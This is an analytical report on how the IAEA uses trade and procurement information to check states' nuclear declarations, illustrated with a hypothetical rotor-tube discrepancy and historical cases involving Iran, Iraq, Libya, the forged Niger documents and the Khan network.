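An enquiry means little until an analyst has compared it with other information about the country. Mead, in *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst*, describes how Malin Ardhammar, a senior IAEA analyst, does this kind of work. She collects states' declarations, information from the agency's technical cooperation projects, industry websites and trade databases, then checks whether they agree on quantities, dates, names and addresses, and on what each nuclear site does.

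For the six letters about magnets, an analyst would first check whether the buyer's country had declared any work on centrifuges. The analyst might then search shipment records for the three trading companies, in case one of them had found another seller. A shared address or telephone number would strengthen the suspicion that the companies were working for the same customer, while evidence that one of them regularly supplied a loudspeaker factory would weaken it.

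The results go to each country's state evaluation group, the safeguards staff who assess all the information about that country. In 2017 these groups received about 90 trade analysis reports, as well as direct updates (Baute and Ardhammar, 2018, *Responding to verification challenges caused by increasing nuclear-related trade*). The reports covered trade flows, the country's industry, the IAEA's technical cooperation and specific questions about procurement.

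The group also works out how the country could obtain material for a weapon, including by building undeclared plants. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that the group sets targets for detecting each step along these paths. An enquiry about centrifuge magnets would be relevant to the enrichment step. It could lead the group, for example, to look more closely at satellite images of certain workshops or to reconsider how quickly the country could build an enrichment plant.

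If the inconsistency remains, the IAEA can question the government or send inspectors, within the limits of the safeguards agreement. Enquiries have an advantage here over Annex II reports, because a dishonest importer asked to confirm a report can copy its details. With an enquiry, the IAEA can ask the state where it got its magnets without revealing the supplier's details, so the state has to answer without knowing what the IAEA will compare its answer with.

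### How much information arrives

The IAEA had contacted about 20 states by the end of 2007. Its *Strengthening the effectiveness and improving the efficiency of the safeguards system* (2013) refers only to "a number of States" that voluntarily provided information on certain enquiries and refused exports. The report for 2019 gives the number of enquiries but not the number of states that sent them.

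| Year | Unfilled enquiries reported to the IAEA | Trade analysis reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | No figure | About 90 |
| 2018 | 130 | 114 |
| 2019 | 160 | 147 |

The 2017 figure comes from Baute and Ardhammar and may not count the same documents as the later figures. Even so, the IAEA produced more trade analysis in 2019 than in 2018. The Director General's 2025 report still lists trade information among the sources for evaluating states, but its section on information analysis gives no newer count of enquiries.

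The 160 enquiries in 2019 amount to about three a week worldwide. The number of attempted purchases may be lower, because one buyer can send several enquiries. The 23% increase over 2018 could mean that more buyers were trying, more companies were reporting, or both. The IAEA evidently wanted more information. The National Nuclear Laboratory's *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards* describes a project, active between 2016 and 2021, that included discussions on better ways to acquire trade information.

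The largest known gap is the Nuclear Suppliers Group's refusal notices. When a member refuses to license an export, it informs the others so that none unknowingly approves the same sale. These notices would give the IAEA a single source of refusals from dozens of supplier countries, but Tarvainen reported in 2009 that the agency did not receive them regularly. In 2007, Fitzpatrick had urged the group to share both refusals and approvals. Approvals matter because a buyer refused by one country may later get the same goods from another, and the refusal notice alone would suggest that the purchase had failed.

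There is little sign that this has changed. The 2013 report describes states volunteering information on some of their refusals, but no regular supply of such information from the group. The 2019 report gives no figure for refusals, and the 2024 resolution only invites states to cooperate on supply and procurement information.

### Iran's magnets

Iran's purchases for the P-2, a more advanced centrifuge than the model it was then installing, show how useful an enquiry can be. The P-2 uses ring magnets to steady the top of the spinning rotor without touching it. In October 2003 Iran gave the IAEA what it called a full account of its nuclear activities, but left out the P-2. When the IAEA asked about it in January 2004, Iran acknowledged that it had received drawings of the machine from abroad in the 1990s. It added that a private company in Tehran had run a small programme of mechanical tests,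 and that Iran had made its P-2 components domestically.

The magnets did not fit this account. Director General Mohamed ElBaradei wrote in his 1 June 2004 report to the Board of Governors that the company's owner had acknowledged importing P-2 magnets from Asian suppliers. The owner had also asked a European intermediary about buying 4,000 magnets suitable for P-2 centrifuges, but maintained that the intermediary had never delivered any.

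The unfilled request for 4,000 magnets was in some ways more revealing than the completed purchases, because it suggested that someone had at least considered building far more centrifuges than a few mechanical tests required. But it did not prove that Iran had planned a plant of that size, since a buyer may ask about a large quantity to get a better price or a quicker reply.

Iran objected that it had not hidden the imports, and it was partly right. The IAEA checked its recording of a January interview and found that a representative of the company had mentioned buying magnets abroad. In June it conceded this to the Board and corrected its report. The mistake was embarrassing because the IAEA was accusing Iran of changing its story. However, the correction concerned only the imports mentioned in the interview, not the enquiry about 4,000 more magnets.

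The enquiry also left open whether anyone had worked on the P-2 drawings between 1995 and 2002. Iran claimed that nobody had, but in September 2004 ElBaradei reported that Iran's reasons for the gap did not give the IAEA enough assurance of this. A record of one approach to a supplier could show that Iran's account of its purchases was incomplete, but not what had happened in the seven years before.

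The IAEA settled most of the matter in November 2007. By then it had visited the workshop and examined the owner's contract, progress reports and logbooks, along with its information on procurement enquiries. It concluded that Iran's account of its declared P-2 research was consistent with these findings. Suppliers' information that had first counted against Iran thus became part of the evidence for its account, which suggests that the IAEA did not use such information only to make accusations.

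### The forged Niger documents

The greatest danger in relying on information from others is that someone may have invented it. The best-known example in the IAEA's history predates the outreach programme and concerns a supposed sale. In 2002 and early 2003, the British and American governments claimed that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa. On 4 February 2003, weeks before the invasion of Iraq, the United States gave the IAEA copies of what appeared to be official letters about an agreement for Niger to sell Iraq about 500 tonnes of uranium.

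The IAEA asked Iraq and Niger about the reported uranium sale, and both denied it. These denials proved little, since both governments would also have denied a secret deal. But Iraq also gave a full explanation of its relations with Niger. An Iraqi official had visited Niger and other African countries in February 1999, and Iraq suggested that this trip might have led to the reports.

The IAEA then compared the form, format, contents and signatures of the suspect letters with those of genuine correspondence it had obtained from several parts of Niger's government. Some of the mistakes that later became public were crude. One letter from October 2000 carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989, and another cited Niger's constitution of 1965 instead of the one adopted in 1999.

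On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that the documents were "not authentic" and that outside experts agreed. He called the specific allegations unfounded but promised to follow up any other evidence that Iraq had tried to import nuclear material. He was right to leave that possibility open, because a forged contract does not prove that Iraq never looked for uranium.

The test took about a month, and it worked partly because the forgers had made so many specific claims. Letters from named officials under a particular constitution can be compared with public facts and genuine papers. An email from an obscure trading company asking for the price of a pump is much harder to test. Such an email has no official letterhead, the company may exist only on paper, and a rival or an intelligence service could easily send one in the name of someone else's nuclear programme.

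### The dispute over third-party information

Information from third parties can be forged. A supplier may also misunderstand an innocent order, and governments can choose what to share. Between 2012 and 2014, when the IAEA was explaining its approach to evaluating whole states, Russia objected that intelligence from other countries could bring politics into what should be technical conclusions.

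The IAEA says it checks information before relying on it. Its 2024 resolution calls for "rigorously reviewed and validated information" and requires the agency to assess outside information for accuracy, credibility and relevance. The resolution also recalls an assurance that the agency will use safeguards information only to implement the agreement with the state concerned.

The resolution's wording also suggests that support for procurement analysis has become more cautious. The change is small, but diplomats negotiate such wording carefully. The version that Tarvainen quoted in 2009 welcomed efforts to strengthen safeguards, "including" the IAEA's work on supply and procurement information. The 2024 text still welcomes the efforts but only "takes note of" this work, and adds that the work must be consistent with the IAEA's Statute and the relevant safeguards agreements.

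The IAEA can guard well against forgery by checking information against independent evidence. Two governments may report the same purchase because both heard about it from a third government. A customs record from the seller's country, or an invoice found in the buyer's workshop, is stronger evidence than a second report of unknown origin. In the Niger case the IAEA used genuine government correspondence, and in Iran it spoke to the buyer and later examined his papers.

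Mistakes by suppliers are also fairly easy to manage if the IAEA responds to a reported enquiry by asking the state about it. The state can then show that a loudspeaker factory needed the magnets. Resolving a mistake is harder when the IAEA has promised to protect its source. If it cannot disclose the date of the enquiry or the name of the trading company, an innocent government may be unable to find the order and explain it.

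Checking does much less to correct selective reporting, because the IAEA can only examine the information it receives. Suppose all 12 countries that report enquiries are on bad terms with state A and good terms with state B. Every report about A could be accurate, yet A would look more suspicious than B even if both were trying to buy the same goods. Buyers that use suppliers in countries outside the programme would not appear in the reports.

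If the Nuclear Suppliers Group routinely sent the IAEA its refusal notices, this problem would be smaller, since members would have less freedom to choose which cases the IAEA hears about. Some bias would remain, because governments would still decide whose orders to refuse. But states that worry about selective intelligence have a good reason to support automatic reporting. So far, the IAEA has had to depend on what individual governments choose to send.

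## How a discrepancy is judged and followed up

IAEA analysts combine export reports, customs figures and suppliers' letters to test whether everything the agency knows about a country is consistent, a process it calls consistency analysis. *States' Reporting of Annex II Exports (AP) and the Significance for Safeguards* (Sevini, Idinger and colleagues, 2014), presented at an IAEA symposium, explains how equipment export reports contribute to this analysis. The slides show a cycle in which analysts compare a state's declarations with other information, inspectors plan visits to check whatever looks odd, and the results go into the next comparison.

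States must also report on manufacturing under Annex I of the Additional Protocol. It lists 15 activities, such as making rotor tubes, zirconium tubes or reactor control rods, and a state must describe the scale of each one at every location. If a state both makes and exports nuclear equipment, the IAEA can therefore compare its manufacturing declarations with its export declarations.

### Questions for the seller and the buyer

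The analyst starts with an exporting state's factories. A country that exports zirconium tubes has probably declared a plant that makes them. The plant's output should roughly equal the needs of the country's own nuclear industry plus its reported exports. If the country has no domestic use for the tubes, nearly all of them should appear in its export reports.

An importing state's purchases should fit the reactors and fuel plants it has declared. Some purchases also imply further work. A country that buys rotor tubes, for example, presumably plans to assemble centrifuges, which is itself an Annex I activity. The analyst also looks for missing purchases. If a country is expanding an enrichment plant but has declared neither making nor buying rotor tubes, the tubes must come from a source that its declarations don't show.

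Sevini and colleagues also ask whether known nuclear cooperation or trade agreements between the two states show up in the export reports. If two governments have announced the sale of a reactor, a pressure vessel should eventually appear on the seller's quarterly form. A series of exports with no known agreement deserves a closer look.

These questions work less well when the exporting state has nuclear weapons. Under the protocol text published by the UK government (2024), the United Kingdom has to describe Annex I manufacturing only if the work is linked to the fuel cycle of a state without nuclear weapons. An analyst therefore cannot compare total British production of an item with British needs and exports. This matters little for judging the United Kingdom, which already has nuclear weapons, but it removes one way to notice a missing British export report.

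### The case of the 10,000 rotor tubes

Sevini and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictitious State A, which is expanding its declared centrifuge plant. In one year State A made about 10,000 rotor tubes and assembled about 3,000 centrifuges. It also reported exporting 1,000 tubes to State B. The speakers asked their audience whether these figures were consistent and what else the IAEA would need to know.

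If each centrifuge has one tube, State A has used or sold 4,000 tubes and the other 6,000 have no declared use. They would be enough for twice as many centrifuges as State A assembled that year. But the model protocol's description of a rotor also allows for several tubes joined together, which changes the result completely:

| | One tube per centrifuge | Two tubes | Three tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
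| Tubes made | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tubes in the 3,000 centrifuges | 3,000 | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Tubes exported | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tubes left over | 6,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

If each centrifuge uses three tubes, none are missing. The IAEA should therefore find out how State A builds its rotors before asking more pointed questions. Inspectors who visit the declared plant may already know. If they don't, State A may be slow to give details, since rotor designs are commercial secrets and would help anyone trying to build a centrifuge.

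Suppose the answer is one tube per centrifuge. The most likely explanation for the 6,000 is a stockpile for the expansion. The declaration covers the scale of production but not stocks, so inspectors would have to count the tubes in the store. Later declarations would also help, because a difference caused by timing disappears within a few years, while one caused by sending tubes to a secret plant remains. For example, if State A makes 4,000 tubes the following year, assembles 9,000 centrifuges and exports another 1,000 tubes, it will have used up the stockpile exactly.

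State A might also have scrapped some tubes, because a flawed one can break at high speed. Scrap could hardly explain the whole difference, since the factory would have had to reject 60% of its output. Its quality-control records would show the actual rejection rate, and the scrapped tubes, or a record of their destruction, should still exist. State A might also have sold tubes without reporting the sale on a quarterly form. The factory's invoices would show the sale, which could be legal if State A and the buyer are both EU states without nuclear weapons.

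The worrying explanations are that State A has an undeclared enrichment plant or has secretly sold the tubes. The three figures give the IAEA good reason to ask for the stock count, the quality-control records and the invoices, but they do not make either explanation more likely than a stockpile.

State B's 1,000 tubes need a separate check. If State B has declared a centrifuge plant and is adding about 1,000 single-tube machines, the purchase makes sense. If it has added only 300, about 700 tubes should be in storage. It may also have exported some, and its own export reports should then list tubes or finished rotors. Analysts would also look at State B's trade statistics and at what other countries reported selling to it.

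If State B has declared no enrichment plant and no assembly work, its 1,000 tubes are more alarming than State A's 6,000, because specially designed rotor tubes are needed only for enrichment. The lack of an assembly declaration would be weaker evidence if State B had no Additional Protocol, because it would not have to declare a workshop that handled no nuclear material.

This assumes that State A gave honest figures. A government with a secret plant would do better to declare making only 4,000 tubes, the sum of the 3,000 it used and the 1,000 it exported. The figures would then balance, and the IAEA would need a record that State A had not written, such as customs data showing that it had bought enough carbon fibre for 10,000 tubes. According to Mead, carbon fibre is among the goods that IAEA trade analysts investigate case by case. Consistency analysis can show that a state is buying or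 making more than its declared programme needs, according to the 2023 panel summary by Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues. It works best when a government hid only part of an activity, or when its safeguards authority didn't know what another ministry was doing.

### Other discrepancies and how to test them

Most discrepancies have both an innocent and a worrying explanation, and the useful test is the one whose result would differ between the two.

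| Discrepancy | Usual innocent cause | Worrying cause | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The importer does not confirm a reported export | Late delivery or a cancelled order | The importer is hiding the purchase, or someone diverted it on the way | The carrier's delivery papers |
| A shipment of nuclear material has no matching receipt | Wrong country code or a renamed batch | The receiver is hiding the material, or someone diverted it | Container numbers and seals |
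| The importer mentions a purchase that no exporter reported | The seller's government had no duty to report it | An illicit seller, or a government that hid the sale | The seller's invoice and export licence |
| The two sides give different quantities | Rounding or a part delivery | Some of the goods went to another site | Packing lists, then a count by serial number |
| Customs data show less than the exporter reported | Another customs code or a confidential figure | The goods went to a different country | The customs declaration for that shipment |
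| Customs data show more than the exporter reported | Ordinary goods under the same code | Unreported exports | Descriptions and unit values of single shipments |
| A factory makes more than its declared customers need | Stock, scrap or an unfamiliar design | An undeclared plant or a secret sale | A stock count and the factory's production records |
| A country buys more than its declared plants need | Spare parts or an expansion | An undeclared plant | A count of installed and stored items |
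| A company enquires about goods with no declared use | A non-nuclear customer | Secret procurement | The buyer's contract and finished product |

A mismatch can also arise because two lists have different thresholds. Sevini and colleagues note that the Trigger List now covers nuclear-grade graphite from 1 kilogram, far below Annex II's threshold of 30 tonnes. A licensing office may therefore have records of dozens of legal graphite exports that never appeared in an Annex II report. An analyst who saw those records without knowing the thresholds would suspect a government that had followed the rules.

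Companies hold most of the documents in the last column, so the IAEA usually has to ask a government to obtain them.

### From a desk check to the Board

An analyst first checks for mistakes that the IAEA can find in its own files, such as a wrong code, a duplicate entry or a report that is merely late. This resolves many clerical errors without involving the state, but it cannot establish what a buyer did with the goods.

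Some governments find such mistakes before they report. The IAEA's *Symposium on International Safeguards* (2015) includes an abstract by Osokina and Snytnikov of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, on a Rosatom centre that collects companies' reports of nuclear imports and exports. The centre regularly compares these reports with customs declarations, which foreign analysts can rarely see in full. This makes Russia's reports more reliable, although the IAEA cannot know which discrepancies the centre resolved before reporting.

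Analysts then decide which remaining discrepancies to pursue. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) lists the factors the agency considers for each state, including how well the state cooperates and the IAEA's past experience there. Grigory Berdennikov, a Russian ambassador, told the 2014 symposium that these two factors were subjective because they depended on the opinion of the agency's staff.

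If two countries had the same surplus of rotor tubes, the one with the worse reputation would probably face more questions. But ignoring a country's record would waste useful information, since a surplus is more worrying in a state that has hidden a workshop before. The IAEA has promised uniform procedures for all states with the same type of agreement. It could keep that promise by asking every state the same first question about a given surplus, and letting the state's record affect only how much proof the IAEA wants in reply.

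If the discrepancy concerns reported equipment, the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm the delivery. A state with a protocol has 60 days to do so. If State B confirms, the IAEA learns that it admits having the tubes and where it says they are, but not what it is doing with them. If State B writes "not received", the analyst must ask State A for the shipping papers. State B could give that answer to gain time, but it would risk being proved wrong by a signed delivery note.

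The IAEA next asks the state directly. Under the model protocol, a state must clarify what it has declared if the IAEA asks and the matter is relevant to safeguards. The comprehensive agreement contains a similar duty for reports on nuclear material. The protocol also bars the IAEA from drawing a conclusion about an inconsistency until the state has had a chance to explain it. A question can settle matters that need only information, such as the number of tubes in a rotor.

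This is also the easiest step to drag out, because the model protocol sets no deadline for such clarifications. A government can answer each letter only in part and wait for the next one. But each answer gives inspectors another statement to check later, and a government that invents its explanation piece by piece may contradict itself.

Inspectors can visit when an answer needs checking on site. Mead mentions inspections and design information verification, in which inspectors compare a plant with the description the state has submitted. For a rotor workshop, the protocol provides complementary access, normally with at least 24 hours' notice. Inspectors could count the tubes in State A's stockpile and compare their serial numbers with the factory's records. The serial numbers matter because a government with some warning could cover a shortfall with tubes from elsewhere.

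Finding all 6,000 tubes in the store would settle the question, while an empty store would show that State A's explanation was false but not where the tubes had gone. A state can delay this step by arguing over which rooms inspectors may enter, or by saying that it cannot provide access and offering documents instead.

In a state without an additional protocol, routine inspections generally don't extend to a workshop that holds no nuclear material. The IAEA can request a special inspection if it finds the state's explanations inadequate, but it needs the state's agreement to visit places outside routine inspections. If the state refuses and the IAEA considers the visit essential and urgent, its Board of Governors can demand access.

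The Board of Governors is the last step inside the IAEA. It can call on the state to act and can refer the case to the UN Security Council. For a referral under the comprehensive agreement, the Board only has to find that the IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion. The Board can increase the pressure on a government, but its decisions do not locate missing items such as rotor tubes.

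Even then, a state can stall by cooperating only partly. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (IAEA, 2015) records that Iran had carried out 16 of the 18 practical measures agreed with the agency. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, told the symposium in October 2014 that the IAEA still could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The case stayed open because of the remaining measures, but Iran could cite its progress on the others.

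Berdennikov wanted a shorter procedure for states without a protocol. The IAEA would first ask the state about any sign of undeclared activity and, if the answer was unsatisfactory, report the matter to the Board with the background. He also wanted the IAEA to disclose the origin of any information it used from outside its inspections, and to defend that information in open discussion at the Board. These changes would protect an innocent state from an endless inquiry and let it answer its accusers. But they would bring minor technical questions before a political body and break the confidentiality that companies' reports depend on.

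The IAEA has a quieter form of pressure on states with a protocol, because only they can receive what it calls the broader conclusion. It draws this conclusion once it is satisfied that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, and it can then often reduce its inspections. Canada has this status, and its national regulator reports a 70% reduction in fieldwork in an abstract in the symposium proceedings. An unanswered question can put the conclusion at risk, so an honest government has a practical reason to look for a missing invoice.

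### Why resolved cases stay secret

A discrepancy resolved by a corrected code or a successful stock count normally leaves no public record. The comprehensive agreement obliges the IAEA to protect commercial and industrial secrets it learns through safeguards, and limits who may see the details. The parties also rarely want publicity, because the government would have to admit a mistake, the company would reveal its customers, and the IAEA would risk losing their cooperation next time. The agency's annual implementation report to the Board is also for official use only.

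Outsiders therefore hear mainly about cases that the IAEA and the state could not settle quietly. This makes the method look more confrontational than it probably is, and its success rate can't be calculated from public sources. In a hypothetical year with 1,000 discrepancies, two reach the Board and turn out to be hidden purchases. The other 998 might all be clerical errors, or 900 might be clerical errors and 98 undeclared purchases that governments admitted and corrected once the IAEA asked. The public would see the same two cases either way, but the share of discrepancies that revealed an undeclared purchase would be 0.2% in the first scenario and 10% in the second.

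The IAEA could narrow this uncertainty without naming anyone by publishing how many discrepancies it opened and closed each year, and why it closed them. These figures would show how often the method raises a false alarm. Nardi's 1986 article gave similar totals for unmatched shipments of nuclear material.

They would not show how often it misses something, and the IAEA doesn't know this either. Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues quote Hans Blix's remark that the assurance gained from finding nothing is closely tied to the information and access the agency had. If a country reports little, a year without discrepancies is weak evidence that it bought nothing in secret. Misses can be studied only by taking purchases that were uncovered by other means and checking whether the records available at the time could have revealed them.

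## Undeclared imports and how they came to light

Iraq, Iran and Libya all hid nuclear imports from the IAEA, which later worked out much of what they had bought. The seller revealed only one of these imports, the uranium that Iran bought from China in 1991. Intelligence agencies, inspectors with unusual powers, or the buyer's own government revealed the others.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq produced some natural uranium compounds at home and bought others abroad, both openly and in secret. The Parliament of Australia's *The Material Balance of Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* reprints the IAEA's October 1997 summary of the Iraqi programme, which says that all the purchased compounds the agency knew of were in its custody. The summary doesn't include quantities, suppliers' names or details of which sales the suppliers had reported, so it can't show whether comparing records at the time would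 have revealed the secret purchases.

The IAEA did not learn of Iraq's weapons programme by comparing records. The press had speculated about secret work for some years, but an IAEA account says no hard information was available. National governments held what little other information existed, and gave the inspectors edited versions of it after the 1991 war. Following these leads, the inspectors first looked for a centrifuge programme, but Iraq had made more progress with electromagnetic separation, which had reached an industrial scale.

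Iraq's own declarations helped only in part. Iraq revised its declaration on 7 July 1991, after a confrontation with inspectors at Falluja, but according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it still denied the real purpose of its weapons plant at Al Atheer and the location of its centrifuge work.

Details of the purchasing took years to emerge. The IAEA's *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1997) describes a meeting in May 1997 at which inspectors asked about the Mukhabarat, Iraq's intelligence service, and Iraqi officials said it had played no part in secret purchases. When the inspectors produced documents showing that it had, the officials promised to investigate. They later explained that its role had been so small that they had forgotten it. About 30 contracts had gone through the Mukhabarat's front company, and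 the officials said suppliers had fulfilled only seven.

The front company also appears in papers that UN inspectors found at the farm of Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, after he defected in 1995. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes a memo of 6 October 1990 about a meeting at the company's offices. An intermediary who claimed to represent Khan had offered Iraq bomb designs and help with enrichment. Iraq's nuclear organisation suspected a trap but recommended asking for a sample. Its former leaders later told inspectors that they never received one. Trade records could not have revealed the offer because nothing crossed a border.

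Inspectors found some imports only by digging them up. By 1997 they had recovered many expensive, corrosion-resistant valves near Lake Tharthar, almost all as good as new. Iraq said it had bought them for possible use in centrifuge cascades, the chains of machines that enrich uranium in stages. Annex II lists special shut-off and control valves only for plants that use gaseous diffusion, an older enrichment method. Valves for centrifuge plants were added to the Trigger List in 2007 but are still not in Annex II, so a supplier might not have to report a similar sale today.

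After inspections resumed in late 2002, the IAEA found no indication that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990, and it rejected the forged letters about a sale from Niger.

### Iran's uranium from China

In 1991 Iran imported 1,000 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, 400 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride and 400 kilograms of uranium dioxide, all of it natural uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) gives these figures but does not name the supplier. A US State Department official said it was China, according to the Arms Control Association.

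Iran had not reported the purchase. The IAEA repeatedly asked the supplier about it and received confirmation only shortly before ElBaradei visited Iran on 21 and 22 February 2003. Iran acknowledged the import during the visit and sent the missing inventory change report on 15 April, more than 11 years late.

The supplier's confirmation made the import very hard to deny. But the IAEA had to ask several times, and it did not state in its report what prompted it to ask. A tip from an intelligence agency is as plausible as a discrepancy in the IAEA's own files. It is also unclear from the report whether China had reported the sale at the time. China first committed to reporting its nuclear exports in 1991, so the IAEA may have had no routine report from either side.

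Iran argued that it had not needed to report the uranium because the total was below one effective kilogram. The total was below that limit, since even if all 1,800 kilograms had been uranium, they would have come to only 0.18 effective kilograms. But the limit applies only to advance notice. Iran still had to include the uranium in an inventory change report, as its agreement had required since 1974. The omission could have been an honest mistake, but Iran had also failed to declare the laboratory where it stored the material, as well as most of what it did with the material.

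Once the IAEA knew how much uranium had arrived, it could ask what Iran had done with all of it. Iran had turned most of the tetrafluoride into uranium metal in 2000, although none of its existing or planned reactors needed metal fuel. It had used some of the dioxide to test processes for a conversion plant and had irradiated small amounts in a research reactor without declaring the irradiation. Some of the waste had gone to a site near Qom, where inspectors could no longer verify it.

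The hexafluoride raised a more serious question. When inspectors checked the three cylinders in March 2003, one of the small ones was lighter than Iran had declared. Iran said that 1.9 kilograms had leaked through faulty valves on the two small cylinders. A later IAEA report records that inspectors examined the cylinders again in September. In October Iran admitted using the missing gas to test centrifuges, after saying for months that it had tested them without nuclear material. The import figure gave inspectors a quantity to compare with what was left, though it could not have exposed the tests on its own.

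### Libya's uranium

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. Ten days later it gave the IAEA a four-page outline of more than 20 years of undeclared work. The agency then compared the outline with documents and testimony from abroad.

The largest import was also the least suspicious. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004) reports that Libya bought 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate, containing 1,587 tonnes of uranium, between 1978 and 1981. Libya had reported the 1,000 tonnes of uranium that arrived after its safeguards agreement took effect in July 1980. It had no duty to report the 587 tonnes that arrived earlier, so more than a third of the uranium was missing from its import reports. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's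 Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) identifies Niger as the source.

Supplier records worked best in this case. The two producers' documents confirmed the total of 1,587 tonnes in 6,367 drums. The IAEA's August 2004 report, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya*, says that inspectors then counted the drums and found all 6,367. They measured 160 randomly chosen drums and weighed and sampled 23 others. Fitzpatrick's 2007 talk adds that Libya had acted as an intermediary for uranium from Niger to Pakistan. If so, that uranium was presumably not part of this total, because all the drums were still in Libya.

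Smaller imports left fewer records. In 1985 Libya sent about 100 kilograms of concentrate to the Soviet Union and got back 56 kilograms of uranium in four compounds, including 39 kilograms as hexafluoride. The compounds were samples for a conversion plant the two countries were discussing. Libya did not report them for nearly 19 years. The Soviet Union had committed in 1974 to reporting its nuclear exports, but the IAEA does not say in its reports whether the Soviet Union reported this one.

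The uranium hexafluoride that arrived in 2000 and 2001 is the most worrying of the uranium imports, because it was ready for enrichment. Libya received two small cylinders in September 2000 and a large one in February 2001, which together held about two tonnes of gas. It said the original deal was for 20 tonnes. Libya disclosed the deliveries about three years after they arrived.

The IAEA never found a supplier's record for this gas. By September 2008 it had worked out how the cylinders travelled to Libya, but not where the uranium came from. It had compared impurities in the gas with historical databases and found no match. According to the Arms Control Association, a Malaysian police report pointed to Pakistan, citing British and American intelligence officials. An IAEA official mentioned uncorroborated information about North Korea. Without a known supplier, the agency's only way to check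 Libya's statement that no more gas had arrived was to interview Libyan officials and members of the network.

In 2002 Libya also bought about 16 kilograms of uranium compounds as laboratory standards. Most of the bottles were labelled as chemicals that contain no uranium. Libya named the supplier in 2005, but the government of the country where the company claimed to be based told the IAEA that the labels were false. The exporting and importing countries' customs records for such a shipment could have matched and still been wrong.

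### Libya's conversion plant and the Khan network

Libya also bought equipment, which its safeguards agreement did not require it to report. In 1984 it ordered a modular conversion plant from a Japanese company through an intermediary. The plant could turn about 30 tonnes of concentrate a year into other uranium compounds or metal. The modules began to arrive in 1986, though most came in 1994, according to the August 2004 report. Libya only partly assembled the plant and never ran it with uranium. The IAEA first saw the modules in December 2003.

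Libya's centrifuges came from Khan's network, which he had built to buy parts for Pakistan's enrichment programme and later used to sell centrifuges. Libya met Khan in 1984 but turned down his offer. It made a deal with the network around 1990 and received drawings and some components in January 1991, but much of the equipment it had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later told the IAEA that they had seen and received some of the goods stored there. Some of the equipment Libya had ordered thus ended up in Iran, and a record of Libya's order would have shown the wrong destination for it.

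Deliveries resumed in 1997 with 20 complete L-1 centrifuges and most of the components for another 200. L-1 was Libya's name for the P-1, an early Pakistani model. In September 2000 Libya received two of the more advanced L-2, or P-2, centrifuges. It then ordered 5,000 and later raised the order to 10,000. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the order required about a million components, and that the finished plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for more than ten weapons a year.

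No government could have reported Libya's order from a single set of sales records. The IAEA lists 13 countries with companies or other bodies that made or shipped the equipment, including Germany, Japan, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Large quantities of components began arriving in December 2002, but no rotating parts had come by the time Libya ended the programme. The network also supplied machine tools, mainly from or through Spain and Italy, for a workshop where Libya could make its own components. Some of these tools were not on the suppliers' dual-use list.

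British and American intelligence agencies found the trade before the IAEA did. They had watched Khan since the late 1970s and had indications by the late 1990s that he was helping Iran. Albright and Hinderstein write that the Pakistani government usually denied American accusations, and that the United States could not or would not provide enough evidence to change Pakistan's position. In early October 2003, Britain and the United States had the German-registered ship *BBC China* diverted to Italy, where the authorities seized centrifuge parts on their way to Libya.

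Even this search missed part of the cargo, a container of L-2 components that reached Libya in March 2004. Libya told the IAEA about the container, but if Libya had still been hiding its programme, inspectors would have had no obvious reason to look for it.

Iran was an earlier customer. According to Albright and Hinderstein, it received centrifuge designs and samples after an offer in 1987, and two containers of P-1 centrifuges in 1994 and 1995. They also say that inspectors who saw Iran's centrifuges in February 2003 recognised a modified Dutch design. By then press reports had drawn attention to Iran's enrichment site at Natanz, and Iran had shown the site to the IAEA. Trade records played no known part in the discovery.

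### Testing the claim of imported traces

In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz. Iran said that it had not enriched any uranium and that the traces had come on used equipment from another country, as PBS (2003) reported that August. An invoice might prove that Iran had bought used centrifuge parts, but not that the parts had been contaminated.

Uranium particles can serve as a record because their composition depends on how they were made. A laboratory can measure how enriched each particle is and how much uranium-236 it contains. Uranium-236 forms in reactors and is almost absent from natural uranium, so the amount helps identify the material an enrichment plant used. If parts from the supplier carry the same kinds of particles as the buyer's centrifuges, contamination abroad is a plausible source of the particles on the centrifuges.

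In Libya, the IAEA also found low and highly enriched uranium in the area where L-1 centrifuges had been tested, and on parts and a measuring instrument. At least one of the centrifuge casings had been used in the supplier's country until 1987, and most of the uranium-236 levels resembled those found there. That country's authorities sampled the suspected source of the components and gave the IAEA the data, but the agency wanted to take its own samples. Otherwise it would have had to trust that country to choose the sampling locations and report the results honestly.

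On 21 May 2005 Pakistan handed over centrifuge components, and the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria took samples from them. In Libya's case, the agency concluded that the results, together with other samples and further information from Pakistan, were consistent with contamination from foreign equipment. ElBaradei reported in September 2005 that the results also tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the highly enriched particles found there. The source of some other particles, particularly low-enriched ones, remained uncertain.

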